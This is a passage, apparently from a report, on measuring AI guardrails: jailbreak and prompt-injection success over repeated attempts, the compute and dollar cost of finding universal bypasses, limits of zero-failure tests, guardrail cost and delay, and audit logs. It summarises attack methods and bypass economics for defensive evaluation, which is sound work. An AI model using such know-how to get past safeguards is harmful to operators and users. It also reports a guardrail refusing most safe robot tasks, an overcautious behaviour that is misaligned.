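If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Under the same assumption of independence, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon.

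Real attempts usually aren't independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99% within 24 attempts, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. The likely reason is that attacks succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and almost never in others. Since the formula can be far off, testers have to measure success at the number of attempts that concerns them.

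With the safeguards on, the attack success rate after 200 tries was 57.1%, so they prevented about a quarter of the breaches that occurred without them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so testing a guardrail only there could not have shown any benefit.

An operator can also limit the number of attempts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's automatic check returns approval to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If our shop froze refunds on an account after five refusals, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have about a 5% chance of succeeding with that account. With 20 accounts, the attacker's overall chance would return to 63%, so evaluators should report whether the limit applies to an account, a person or the whole service.

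### Counting the attacker's computation

Bypass attempts differ greatly in how much computation they need. Filling in a ready-made template takes almost none, while some searches run a model more than a hundred times to choose the next attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore count the arithmetic operations behind each attack. A pass of *L* tokens (pieces of words) through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* operations. They add up the operations used to run the target, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge that decides whether the attack worked.

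They then allow the attacker different numbers of queries, up to ten, and plot a risk-compute curve. One axis shows the share of attacks that have succeeded and the other shows the average computation spent. The main summary figure is the computation at which half of the attacks have succeeded:

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\right\}$$

Here λ is the number of queries allowed, *R̂* is the share of attacks that succeed within that limit, and *C̄* is the average computation. If the success rate never reaches one half, the figure is infinite.

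The table shows results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on 200 harmful requests. Costs are in trillions of operations.

| Attack type | Small model (0.5 billion parameters): success, cost to 50% | Larger model (7 billion): success, cost to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 99%, 8.2 | 94%, 22.8 |
| Rewriting by another model | 99%, 15.5 | 97%, 38.9 |
| Search using the model's internal gradients | 99%, 20.0 | 73%, 399.7 |

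On success rates alone, templates and rewriting look about equally dangerous to the larger model. Rewriting takes 1.7 times as much computation as templates, and the gradient search takes more than 17 times as much. An attacker would try the templates first, so a defence that stops only the gradient search adds little protection.

The gradient search cost 20 times as much on the larger model, but this overstates how much harder that model is to break. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each query costs roughly 15 times as much to run. Only a small part of the increase comes from the attacker needing more queries.

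Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, additional safety training cut the success rate of rewriting from 98% to 75% but raised that of the gradient search from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks in natural language, while the search produces strings that no person would write. They also found that attacks optimised on one open model succeeded 15% of the time against another. An attacker can therefore do much of the searching in private, where the operator's limits on attempts don't apply.

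These experiments used small open models without separate guardrails, and none of the attacks adapted to a defence. Computation is also only part of what an attack requires. Someone attacking a hosted service pays the provider's prices, may lose accounts and needs some skill. The method could still be useful for guardrails if testers drew the curve once with the guardrail on and once with it off.

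### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 test measures the attacker's effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked four leading models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The 360 harmful requests were split evenly among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half had technical content that was harmful whatever the purpose, and the other half had plainly harmful intent.

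The attacks used combinations of 67 known techniques. Of these, 23 frame the request, 21 add something such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 chosen at random and 500 put together by an experienced tester.

Each combination was first tested on eight requests in each area. If it worked on at least half of them, it was tested on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on half, it was tested on all 72 in that area. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal bypass.

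| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely as random ones to yield a universal bypass of Grok, and 26 times as likely for Gemini. Each model did badly in nearly the same areas under both methods, so the expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

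The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent by the number of bypasses found. An attacker needs only one, and ten slight variations on a single idea are easier to miss than ten unrelated ones. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

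This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, enough to distinguish a method that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok in four of the five areas, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. It is higher if the successful candidates are near-duplicates. The random search found no universal bypass in biology for either model. An attacker who skipped the eight-request screening would spend $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

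The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, but the dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed attacker. This attacker is also assumed to have FAR.AI's own software. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest area, at $24. For a careful attacker, the estimated cost for cyber is $206, the highest of the four areas in which Grok failed. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every area, but the paper reports no universal bypass of Grok 4.5 in biology.

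The automated grading makes the 75% threshold stricter than it appears. Human labelling of 600 responses showed that the grader had missed 23.6% of the real bypasses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If the misses were evenly distributed, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the grader to record 75%, so the real number of universal bypasses may be higher. Timm and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models, because the miss rates for Grok and Gemini were similar. But the labelled responses from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no confirmed bypasses, so the grader's miss rate for those families is unknown.

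The test also provides little information about any particular guardrail. Timm and colleagues sent their attacks through each company's ordinary programming interface, with all safeguards in place. A refusal could have come from the model's training, a filter on the prompt or answer, or a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The researchers credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which is plausible, but they could not switch off a layer to see what it contributed.

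Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that includes common adversarial techniques. It separates refusals by the provider's interface from refusals by the model. This shows which of the two stopped a request, but not whether the model would have refused the requests that the interface blocked, so testers still need to run the same attacks with and without the guardrail.

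### What a score of zero means

If every one of *n* independent attempts fails, the true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a slightly lower limit than the Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions.

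Anthropic published results from a prompt-injection test of Claude Code's automatic check. It commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models. All 720 attempts on each model failed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate for each model would be about 0.4%.

However, ten runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. The 0.4% limit is right for those 72 scenarios, but the limit for similar attacks the testers didn't write is closer to 4%. Neither limit applies to attacks of a different kind. A security researcher later got malicious code past the same check with a chain of steps that wasn't among the 72.

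The zero is also very weak evidence that the check works. With the check off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the check had almost nothing left to stop. That rate would be 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. It may be so low partly because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

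OpenAI's equivalent check scored worse on the same scenarios, but there is better evidence that it has an effect. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) without the check and about 42 of 720 (5.83%) with it, so the check prevented roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The zeros on FAR.AI's leaderboard have a similar limit. When 1,000 random combinations include no universal bypass, up to about 0.3% of all combinations might still work, which could be 300,000 attacks out of more than 100 million. Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three to their cost estimate to get the $14,000 floor. The random search found nothing in 12 of the 20 pairings of model and area, including Grok in biology, and all 12 have the same floor. It reflects how much the team searched, so it can't show that one of these defences is stronger than another.

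Even thousands of failed attacks don't prove that a system is safe. Willison (2026) discusses a challenge in which people made about 6,000 failed attempts to get secrets out of an email agent running Claude Opus 4.6. He takes this as a sign that models have become much harder to fool, but he still advises against using them where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

Success rates also treat all bypasses as equally serious. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to the attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A single bypass can have large consequences. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI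 Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restriction at the end of the month after a repair.

### Repairing a bypass

An attacker who learns of our shop's $500 limit might obtain two $450 refunds on the same $450 order. The shop can trace the fault to a rule that considers each refund separately, and add a condition that total refunds on an order may not exceed what the customer paid. With a formal policy, it can also prove that no sequence of refund calls bypasses the new condition. The banking rule that accepted planted payee names also had a fault that could be traced. Once the rule accepted only names from real lookups, every altered run failed.

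Developers can't fix a classifier by correcting a single line. They can retrain it on the attack that got through, change its instructions or give it more information, but then they have to measure it again. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened its check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

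Apollo then retested the check on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the repair works beyond the reported cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the check will catch any particular attack.

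A defender of classifiers could reply that formal policies also have unseen gaps, and that a repair closes only the gaps someone has found. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users had written rules allowing any command that starts Python. Such a rule looks narrow, but a Python program can delete files or send data almost anywhere. A proof about the checker wouldn't expose this mistake in the rule. Anthropic's automatic mode now ignores such rules.

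The reply is persuasive, and the Apollo test strengthens it. One change to the classifier stopped attacks that nobody had reported, while the shop's new condition would stop only refunds above the amount paid. The shop can be much more certain that its condition works, but it has to think of each condition itself or wait for an attack to show that one is needed. After either kind of repair, testers should rerun the attacks that previously failed as well as the one that succeeded. Otherwise they would miss losses like the 2% that Apollo found.

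## Measuring what a guardrail costs

A guardrail on refund requests that stops every attack may still be a bad choice if customers give up waiting for it or it refuses too many honest requests. Fees are the easiest cost to look up and often one of the smallest. An operator should measure five things.

| Part of the cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Added delay | Time the same requests with and without the guardrail, and compare the median and the slowest 1% |
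| Computing and fees | Price a thousand checks from the provider's bill or from the hours of hardware used |
| Memory | Compare peak memory use with and without the guardrail |
| Legitimate work blocked | Count the harmless requests it refuses and the tasks that fail as a result |
| Labour | Log the hours staff spend writing, reviewing and updating the policy |

The median delay doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. If an agent makes 20 checked calls per task and delays are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one call will be among the slowest 1% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Measuring the slowest 1% takes many requests, since a test with 1,000 has only ten in that group. An average can also hide large differences between datasets. Waibl and colleagues report an average delay of 0.21 seconds for the injection detector PIGuard over six datasets, but it took about 0.03 seconds on five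 of them and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contains long prompts.

A guardrail that works in stages can have a low median latency but take much longer on some calls. Anthropic's judge for coding agents writes out its reasoning only when its first answer is to block, so the longest waits would mostly be on those calls.

Labour can easily exceed the fees, though the studies below don't measure it. Suppose an analyst who costs the shop $80 an hour spends 20 hours writing the refund policy and three hours a month updating it. The first year's labour costs $4,480, enough for about 52 million checks by a good dedicated filter at the prices given below. Some designs also move computing costs to this stage. NOMOS, for example, compiles a policy once instead of consulting a model at every call. Keeping durable records of decisions adds to the cost.

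### Adding up the bill

For a given period, the total is

$$C = L + Nc + Hfb + M(1-d)m$$

*L* is the fixed cost of labour and reserved hardware, *N* is the number of checks, and *c* is the price of each check. *H* is the number of harmless cases, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the cost of one wrong block. *M* is the number of harmful cases, *d* the detection rate and *m* the cost of one miss. The formula leaves out delay because few operators can put a price on a second of waiting. It is easier to set a maximum delay and rule out any guardrail that exceeds it.

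Waibl and colleagues calculate the cost of filters that check a model's answers. For a filter accessed through a provider's programming interface (API), they multiply the amount of text processed by the list price. For a filter on a rented graphics processor (GPU), they multiply the processing time by the hourly rate. Qwen3Guard-8B takes 0.13 seconds per answer, so checking a million answers takes about 36 hours and costs $86 at roughly $2.39 an hour.

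Processing a million answers in large batches reduces the cost to $11, though part of the saving may come from the cheaper GPU used for the batched run. GPT-5.2 costs $950 for the same million answers.

Suppose that each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers and that each wrong block costs the shop ten cents. Nearly all of the million answers are harmless, so each filter wrongly blocks about 10,000 of them, which costs $1,000. Adding the fees brings the total to $1,011 for the batched filter, $1,086 for the single one and $1,950 for GPT-5.2. The most expensive filter now costs less than twice as much as the cheapest, although its fee is 86 times as high. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9% would save $100, more than the $75 saved by batching.

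The 1% rate of wrong blocks is an assumption. Neither filter flagged any of the 300 harmless answers in the test, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, so wrong blocks could cost anywhere from nothing to $1,300. A shop choosing between these filters would learn more by measuring false alarms on its own traffic than by negotiating fees.

Misses can matter even more. The next table uses the measured rates and assumes that 100 of the million answers are harmful and that each miss costs $450.

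| Filter | Fees | Wrong blocks | Misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, run singly | $86 | $0 | $1,890 | $1,976 |
| GPT-5.2 | $950 | $0 | $2,070 | $3,020 |
| ministral-3b | $14 | $6,900 | $1,755 | $8,669 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | $0 | $700 | $13,545 | $14,245 |

The free filter costs the most overall because it misses 30% of harmful answers. Ministral-3b misses the fewest but wrongly blocks 6.9% of harmless ones. The $180 difference in the cost of misses between Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2 is within the noise of the test. The ranking also depends on the price assigned to a miss. If each miss cost $10, the free filter and GPT-5.2 would both cost about $1,000, and Qwen3Guard would cost $128.

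These prices assume that the GPU is never idle. Renting one at $1.50 an hour costs about $1,095 a month, even if the shop checks only 10,000 answers, which GPT-5.2 would check for $9.50. The rented GPU becomes cheaper than GPT-5.2 at about 1.2 million answers a month, and cheaper than ministral-3b's fees only at about 78 million. As Waibl and colleagues conclude, cost depends more on how an operator runs a filter than on whether it is a dedicated filter or a general model.

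### Security, efficiency and utility

The survey by Wang and colleagues proposes a framework that covers three properties at once. It measures security by the two attack rates described earlier and utility by the false-positive rate. For efficiency, it has two measures:

$$\text{extra delay} = T_{\text{guarded}} - T_{\text{model}}$$

$$\text{extra memory} = M_{\text{guarded}} - M_{\text{model}}$$

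*T* is the average response time and *M* is the peak GPU memory. Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 13 guardrail set-ups, using nine kinds of attack, 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful.

Attacks on the unguarded model, Llama-3-8B, succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, cut that to 13.5% when it checked prompts. This was the best result, but it also used the most memory and was among the slowest guardrails. Most of the other guardrails added no more than half a second.

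SmoothLLM sends altered copies of each prompt to the model and takes a vote on the answers. It needed no extra memory, but attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time, more often than with no guardrail. One version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to check prompts, wrongly flagged 22.1% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues ranked the set-ups by scaling five measures from 0 to 1 and averaging them. Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard came first, although 59.7% of attacks got past it. The version of GuardReasoner that stopped the most attacks came last.

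This ranking gives memory the same weight as attack success, which makes little sense for an operator who calls a hosted filter and uses none of their own GPU memory. If we average only the other four scores, the version of WildGuard that checks answers ranks first and Prompt Guard drops to fourth.

WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless prompts that look harmful when it checked the prompts, but fewer than 5% when it checked the model's answers. Checking answers took longer for every filter tested on both, because the model has to finish writing first.

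Prompt checks sometimes reduced the total delay under attack, because the model never ran on prompts the guardrail blocked. This saves time only on blocked prompts, so a test made up of attacks will understate how long ordinary customers wait.

### Whether better protection always costs more

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that lowering the risk of harmful answers getting through necessarily makes something else worse. They divide the possible losses into two. Utility loss is the average fall in the quality of the answers:

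$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(y)-U(y')\,]$$

Here *y* is the original answer, *y′* is what remains of it after the guardrail, and *U* measures how useful each is. Usability loss consists of false positives and delay.

In tests of commercial filters, open classifiers and LLM judges, average delays ranged from 0.04 to 8.9 seconds. Each judge was tested with a short instruction, a detailed one, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. For GPT-4o, the detailed instruction raised the average F1 score over five sets of attacks from 0.79 to 0.86 and the delay from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. Asking for reasoning raised the delay to 4.8 seconds, and the score fell to 0.85. Reasoning didn't improve on the detailed instruction for Mistral Large either, but it did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Operators should therefore test whether reasoning improves their judge's score before accepting the longer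 delay.

All of these judges are old models, so their delays are weak evidence of how long current models take. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose filter was among the fastest they tested, at about 0.05 seconds.

An operator choosing between guardrail products can sometimes get better protection, higher speed and a lower price together. In BELLS-O, two dedicated filters, Qwen3Guard-8B and X-Guard, both ran on rented GPUs. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of harmful requests and took 0.19 seconds, while X-Guard detected 83.1% and took 1.44 seconds. Qwen3Guard also cost about a seventh as much when run singly, and neither filter flagged more than 0.1% of harmless requests. Better protection is more likely to require a trade-off when an operator already has a good filter and is deciding how strict to make it.

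### Why the label doesn't predict the delay

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the survey's researchers, timed different guardrail designs separately. It tested them in a simulator where a language model plans a household robot's actions. It measured the guardrail's processing time on safe tasks, excluding the time taken by the planner and the simulator.

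| Guardrail | Type, as the study labels it | What it does during a task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Rule-based | Matches text and object states against fixed rules | Practically 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | Model-based | Makes one classifier call per check | 0.12 to 0.60 |
| RoboGuard | Rule-based | Uses a language model to turn general rules into logic for each scene | 7.59 |
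| MADRA | Agent-based | Has several models debate the instruction | 9.72 |
| RoboSafe | Rule-based | Uses a language model to reason about every action | 22.81 |

The fastest and slowest guardrails are both labelled rule-based, meaning that they decide by comparing an action with explicit rules. Their delay depends mainly on how they get the rules and facts for that comparison. Checking whether a refund is below $500 takes almost no time, but asking a language model whether the customer has consented means waiting for its answer, even if a fixed rule then uses the result. An operator can estimate the delay better from the number of model calls per action and the amount of text each call produces than from the label.

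A guardrail that adds little delay can still stop few attacks or block many safe tasks. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, 47.7% of attacks led to the harmful outcome. AgentSpec reduced this to only 35.6%. RoboSafe reduced it to 5.8%, but it also refused 91.0% of safe instructions and cut the robot's completion rate on safe tasks from 64.8% to 11.3%. For a user who wants the robot to do chores, those refusals are a much bigger drawback than the 23 seconds.

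Refusals can also make a guardrail look fast. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, the robot appeared to be 9% faster with one version of Llama Guard than with no guardrail. The guardrail had wrongly stopped 18.4% of the safe tasks, and these shortened runs lowered the average time. Testers can avoid this by comparing only tasks that ran to the end both with and without the guardrail.

Wang and colleagues also give the total time as a multiple of the unguarded robot's time. RoboSafe's multiple was 4.45 with GPT-4o as the planner and 20.40 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a multiple measured with one planner may be badly wrong for another. Reporting the added seconds alongside the multiple makes the result easier to interpret.

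### Other timing pitfalls

Network distance can distort a comparison of guardrail speeds. Waibl and colleagues called hosted systems from one machine in the United States and left network time out of the figures for filters they ran themselves. In content moderation, dedicated filters were about five times as fast as general models overall, but only about three times as fast when the team compared hosted systems alone. An organization in another country should time the filter from its own servers.

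Processing hundreds of answers together on a GPU lowers the price of each one but can add delay, because an answer may have to wait for the others. BELLS-O measured Qwen3Guard's delay of 0.13 seconds by running answers one at a time, but based its $11 price on batches of 512, so an operator can't assume that one set-up will deliver both. If answers arrived once a second and the server waited for a full batch of 512, the first answer would be held for more than eight minutes.

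A guardrail that does less computation doesn't always respond faster. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) timed models that check whether a web agent's recorded actions break a written policy. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters used 45.7 trillion operations per check and took 305 milliseconds. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters used 13.8 trillion, less than a third as many, but took 3,640 milliseconds. Memory, the number of GPUs and the serving software also affect the delay, so computation and delay need to be measured separately.

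Wen and colleagues trained a much smaller model for this task. It took 22.5 milliseconds and scored an F1 of 0.876, close to the 0.888 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In a simulation where it could block an action before the agent took it, the share of tasks completed without breaking the policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. A fast guardrail can therefore help an agent complete more tasks without breaking the policy.

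Their summary score is less useful:

$$\text{efficiency-adjusted F1} = \frac{\text{F1}\times 1000}{\text{delay in milliseconds}}$$

The small model scores 38.9, more than twice any rival's score. But the score rewards speed even more heavily than CircleGuardBench's composite does. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.60 and, if it took one millisecond, would score about 600.

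Testers should record the time to the first visible word as well as the time to the last, because many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. Suppose the first words appear after half a second and the whole answer takes eight seconds. A filter that needs the full answer and takes 0.13 seconds adds only 0.13 seconds to the total time, which is what the survey's formula would record. But the customer sees nothing for 8.13 seconds instead of half a second. Checking the answer in pieces would shorten the wait, at the risk of showing the start of a harmful answer before the filter catches it.

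Running a prompt check in parallel with the model can hide its delay. If the check takes *T*ᵍ seconds and the model would show its first word after *T*ᵐ seconds, the added wait is

$$\max(T^{g}, T^{m}) - T^{m}$$

A guardrail can check a prompt while the model starts generating its answer, with the answer held back until the check finishes. If the model takes half a second to produce its first word, a 0.4-second check adds no delay, and a 1.1-second check adds 0.6 seconds. SelfDefend works this way, and Wang and colleagues found its extra delay negligible. The operator still pays for the model's work on rejected prompts, and an agent's check must finish before the agent runs a tool such as one that issues refunds.

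A filter is hardest to time when the model's own developer runs it. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of principles. Waibl and colleagues left them out of BELLS-O because developers typically run such filters around their own models and don't offer them as separate products. Customers can't switch the filter off, so they can't separate its effect on price, speed and refusals from the rest of the service. To isolate that effect, the developer would have to run the same traffic with and without the filter and publish the added computing and extra refusals. Customers can still compare complete services on the same harmless requests.

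Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Shield to Target* that a guardrail can itself be overloaded. Tests should therefore include outages, and count both the unsafe actions that get through if the system skips the check during an outage and the legitimate work that stops if it refuses everything.

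## Measuring whether decisions can be audited

Auditability is an outsider's ability to establish from the records what happened, under which policy, whether the action complied, who was responsible, and whether the records can be trusted. Suppose a customer disputes one of the shop's refunds three months later. Even if the guardrail decided correctly, the shop has to show this to someone who wasn't there, using only what its systems recorded at the time.

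An LLM judge can write a clear explanation of why it approved a refund, but that explanation may have little to do with what caused the verdict, so a readable explanation is not enough for an audit. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested judges that compare two summaries of a document. They left the summaries unchanged and altered only the labels, for example by swapping the labels identifying which summary a language model had written, or by adding an official-looking badge that carried no information. Both the rankings and the explanations shifted with the labels. The effect was much smaller when the judge had to write down its evidence first and then rank the summaries from those notes alone.

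That experiment was about summaries, but the shop could run a similar one on a refund judge by adding a tag the policy never mentions, such as "loyalty member". If the verdict changed while the stated reason still cited only the order history, the stated reason would have omitted what changed the verdict. Stated reasons are still worth keeping because reviewers can use them to decide where to look first.

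### Five dimensions and their metrics

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide auditability into five dimensions and give each one two metrics.

| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Share of phases recorded, such as attempts, approvals and retries; amount of activity missing |
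| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | Share of policies decidable from the record; time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record deserves trust | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record |

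If the guardrail keeps the shop's only log, the first metric equals the guardrail's action coverage, which was 85% in the earlier example. If an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a refund (the order, the amount, the card, the time and the result) and the log omits the card, each logged refund has 80% of the necessary fields. A log that records only that "a refund tool ran" could score 100% on the first metric and close to zero on the second.

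The shop can't calculate the first metric from its own log, because the log doesn't show how many actions are missing. The shop needs a separate count of actions, for example from the payment company or a sensor in the operating system.

Context can change the meaning of an action. Suppose an agent tries to refund $450, the guardrail blocks the call, the customer confirms $45, and the agent retries with that amount. A log that held only the final refund would cover one of the four phases, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the refund went through cleanly or followed a block. A log can also omit who was responsible. If one agent passes a task to another, which then calls an outside service, the log may record the second agent but not the first agent or the person who asked for the work.

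Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a record on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries, so changing one breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: a digital signature covers the entries, so a third party can verify them without relying on the original system.

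A system counts as auditable under this framework if it meets the thresholds for seven of the ten metrics. The operator sets the thresholds, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on what they should be. The individual figures are more useful than the label, because two companies with very different records could both call their systems auditable.

To show that such records add little delay, they cite Aegis, a check on tool calls built by some of the same researchers. It adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and writes signed, hash-chained entries, which qualify as level 3. It records which agent made a call, but not the whole chain of delegation behind it. Nobody has yet used the framework to fully audit a deployed system.

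### A refund rule that nobody can decide

A policy check on a record can find that the action complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. To check a shop's rule that a refund must equal the amount the customer confirmed beforehand, an auditor needs four fields: the amount refunded, the time of the refund, the amount confirmed and the time of the confirmation.

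Suppose the log has this entry for the lamp:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Order | Lamp and other items, $450 in total |
| Tool | Refund |
| Amount | $45 |
| Time | 10:15 |
| Guardrail's decision | Allowed |
| Customer's confirmation | No such field |

The refund was for the right amount, but the record doesn't contain evidence that the customer agreed to it. The rule is therefore undecidable for this refund, as it would be for a wrongful refund of $450. Nian and colleagues state the general proposition that if a policy requires a field that is missing from every relevant entry, no verdict is possible, however many events the log contains.

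If the shop has six rules and the record can decide the other five, the share of policies decidable is

$$\frac{\text{policies with a verdict of "complied" or "violated"}}{\text{all policies}} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%$$

The shop needs to record the confirmed amount, the time, and an identifier that leads to the customer's confirmation. An entry reading "confirmation check: passed" would not be enough, because the auditor could not verify that the guardrail was right. The shop might recover some old cases from chat transcripts, if it kept them, but someone would have to decide what each "yes, please" referred to. The same gap limits what researchers can learn from AgentDojo's traces, none of which contains an approval.

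### Claims that an auditor can settle

Companies usually make claims about all of an agent's actions rather than one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
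- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent never refunds money without the customer's consent" includes none of these. The shop could instead claim that every refund the agent issued in March met version 3 of its refund policy. The auditor would compare the payment company's list of refunds with the confirmation system's log and count any refund without a matching earlier confirmation as a violation.

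The verdict on such a claim is "contradicted" if the records establish at least one violation, "supported" if they show that no action is missing from them and that every action complied, and "undecidable" otherwise. If the verdict is "undecidable", the auditor also names the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented law-firm-style case in which a company says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the authorisation server, which issues the approvals the policy requires, has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete for that period, the missing approval contradicts the company's claim. For another email, the company lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. The auditor can't call this email a violation,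 because an approval may have been recorded in the lost log.

Supporting a claim about all of an agent's actions takes far more evidence than contradicting it. An agent's log for a month might list only compliant refunds, either because every refund complied or because the agent's software left out a wrongful one. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. An agent's own log therefore can't support a claim about all its actions, even if it is signed. The auditor needs a record from a party that the agent and its operators don't control, such as the payment company.

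Zhao and colleagues haven't tested how well auditors would apply the method. It also covers only rules that auditors can check from a record alone, so they couldn't use it to determine whether the agent had treated a customer fairly.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Many products protect their logs with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if the data change. Each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

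$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}\bigl(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i\bigr)$$

Here *eᵢ* is the *i*-th entry, *hᵢ* is its fingerprint, ∥ joins two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes the amount in entry 400 of 1,000, the entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint, and recalculating that fingerprint breaks the link to entry 401.

However, checking the chain verifies only the entries still in it. If a crash destroys the last three of the 1,000 entries, the remaining 997 still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a filter for screen-sharing assistants, acknowledges that its chain check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. Someone with full control of the database can also change entry 400 and recalculate every fingerprint after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the chain with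 a copy of its latest fingerprint kept elsewhere. An outside copy also reveals lost entries, but only those written before the operator made the copy.

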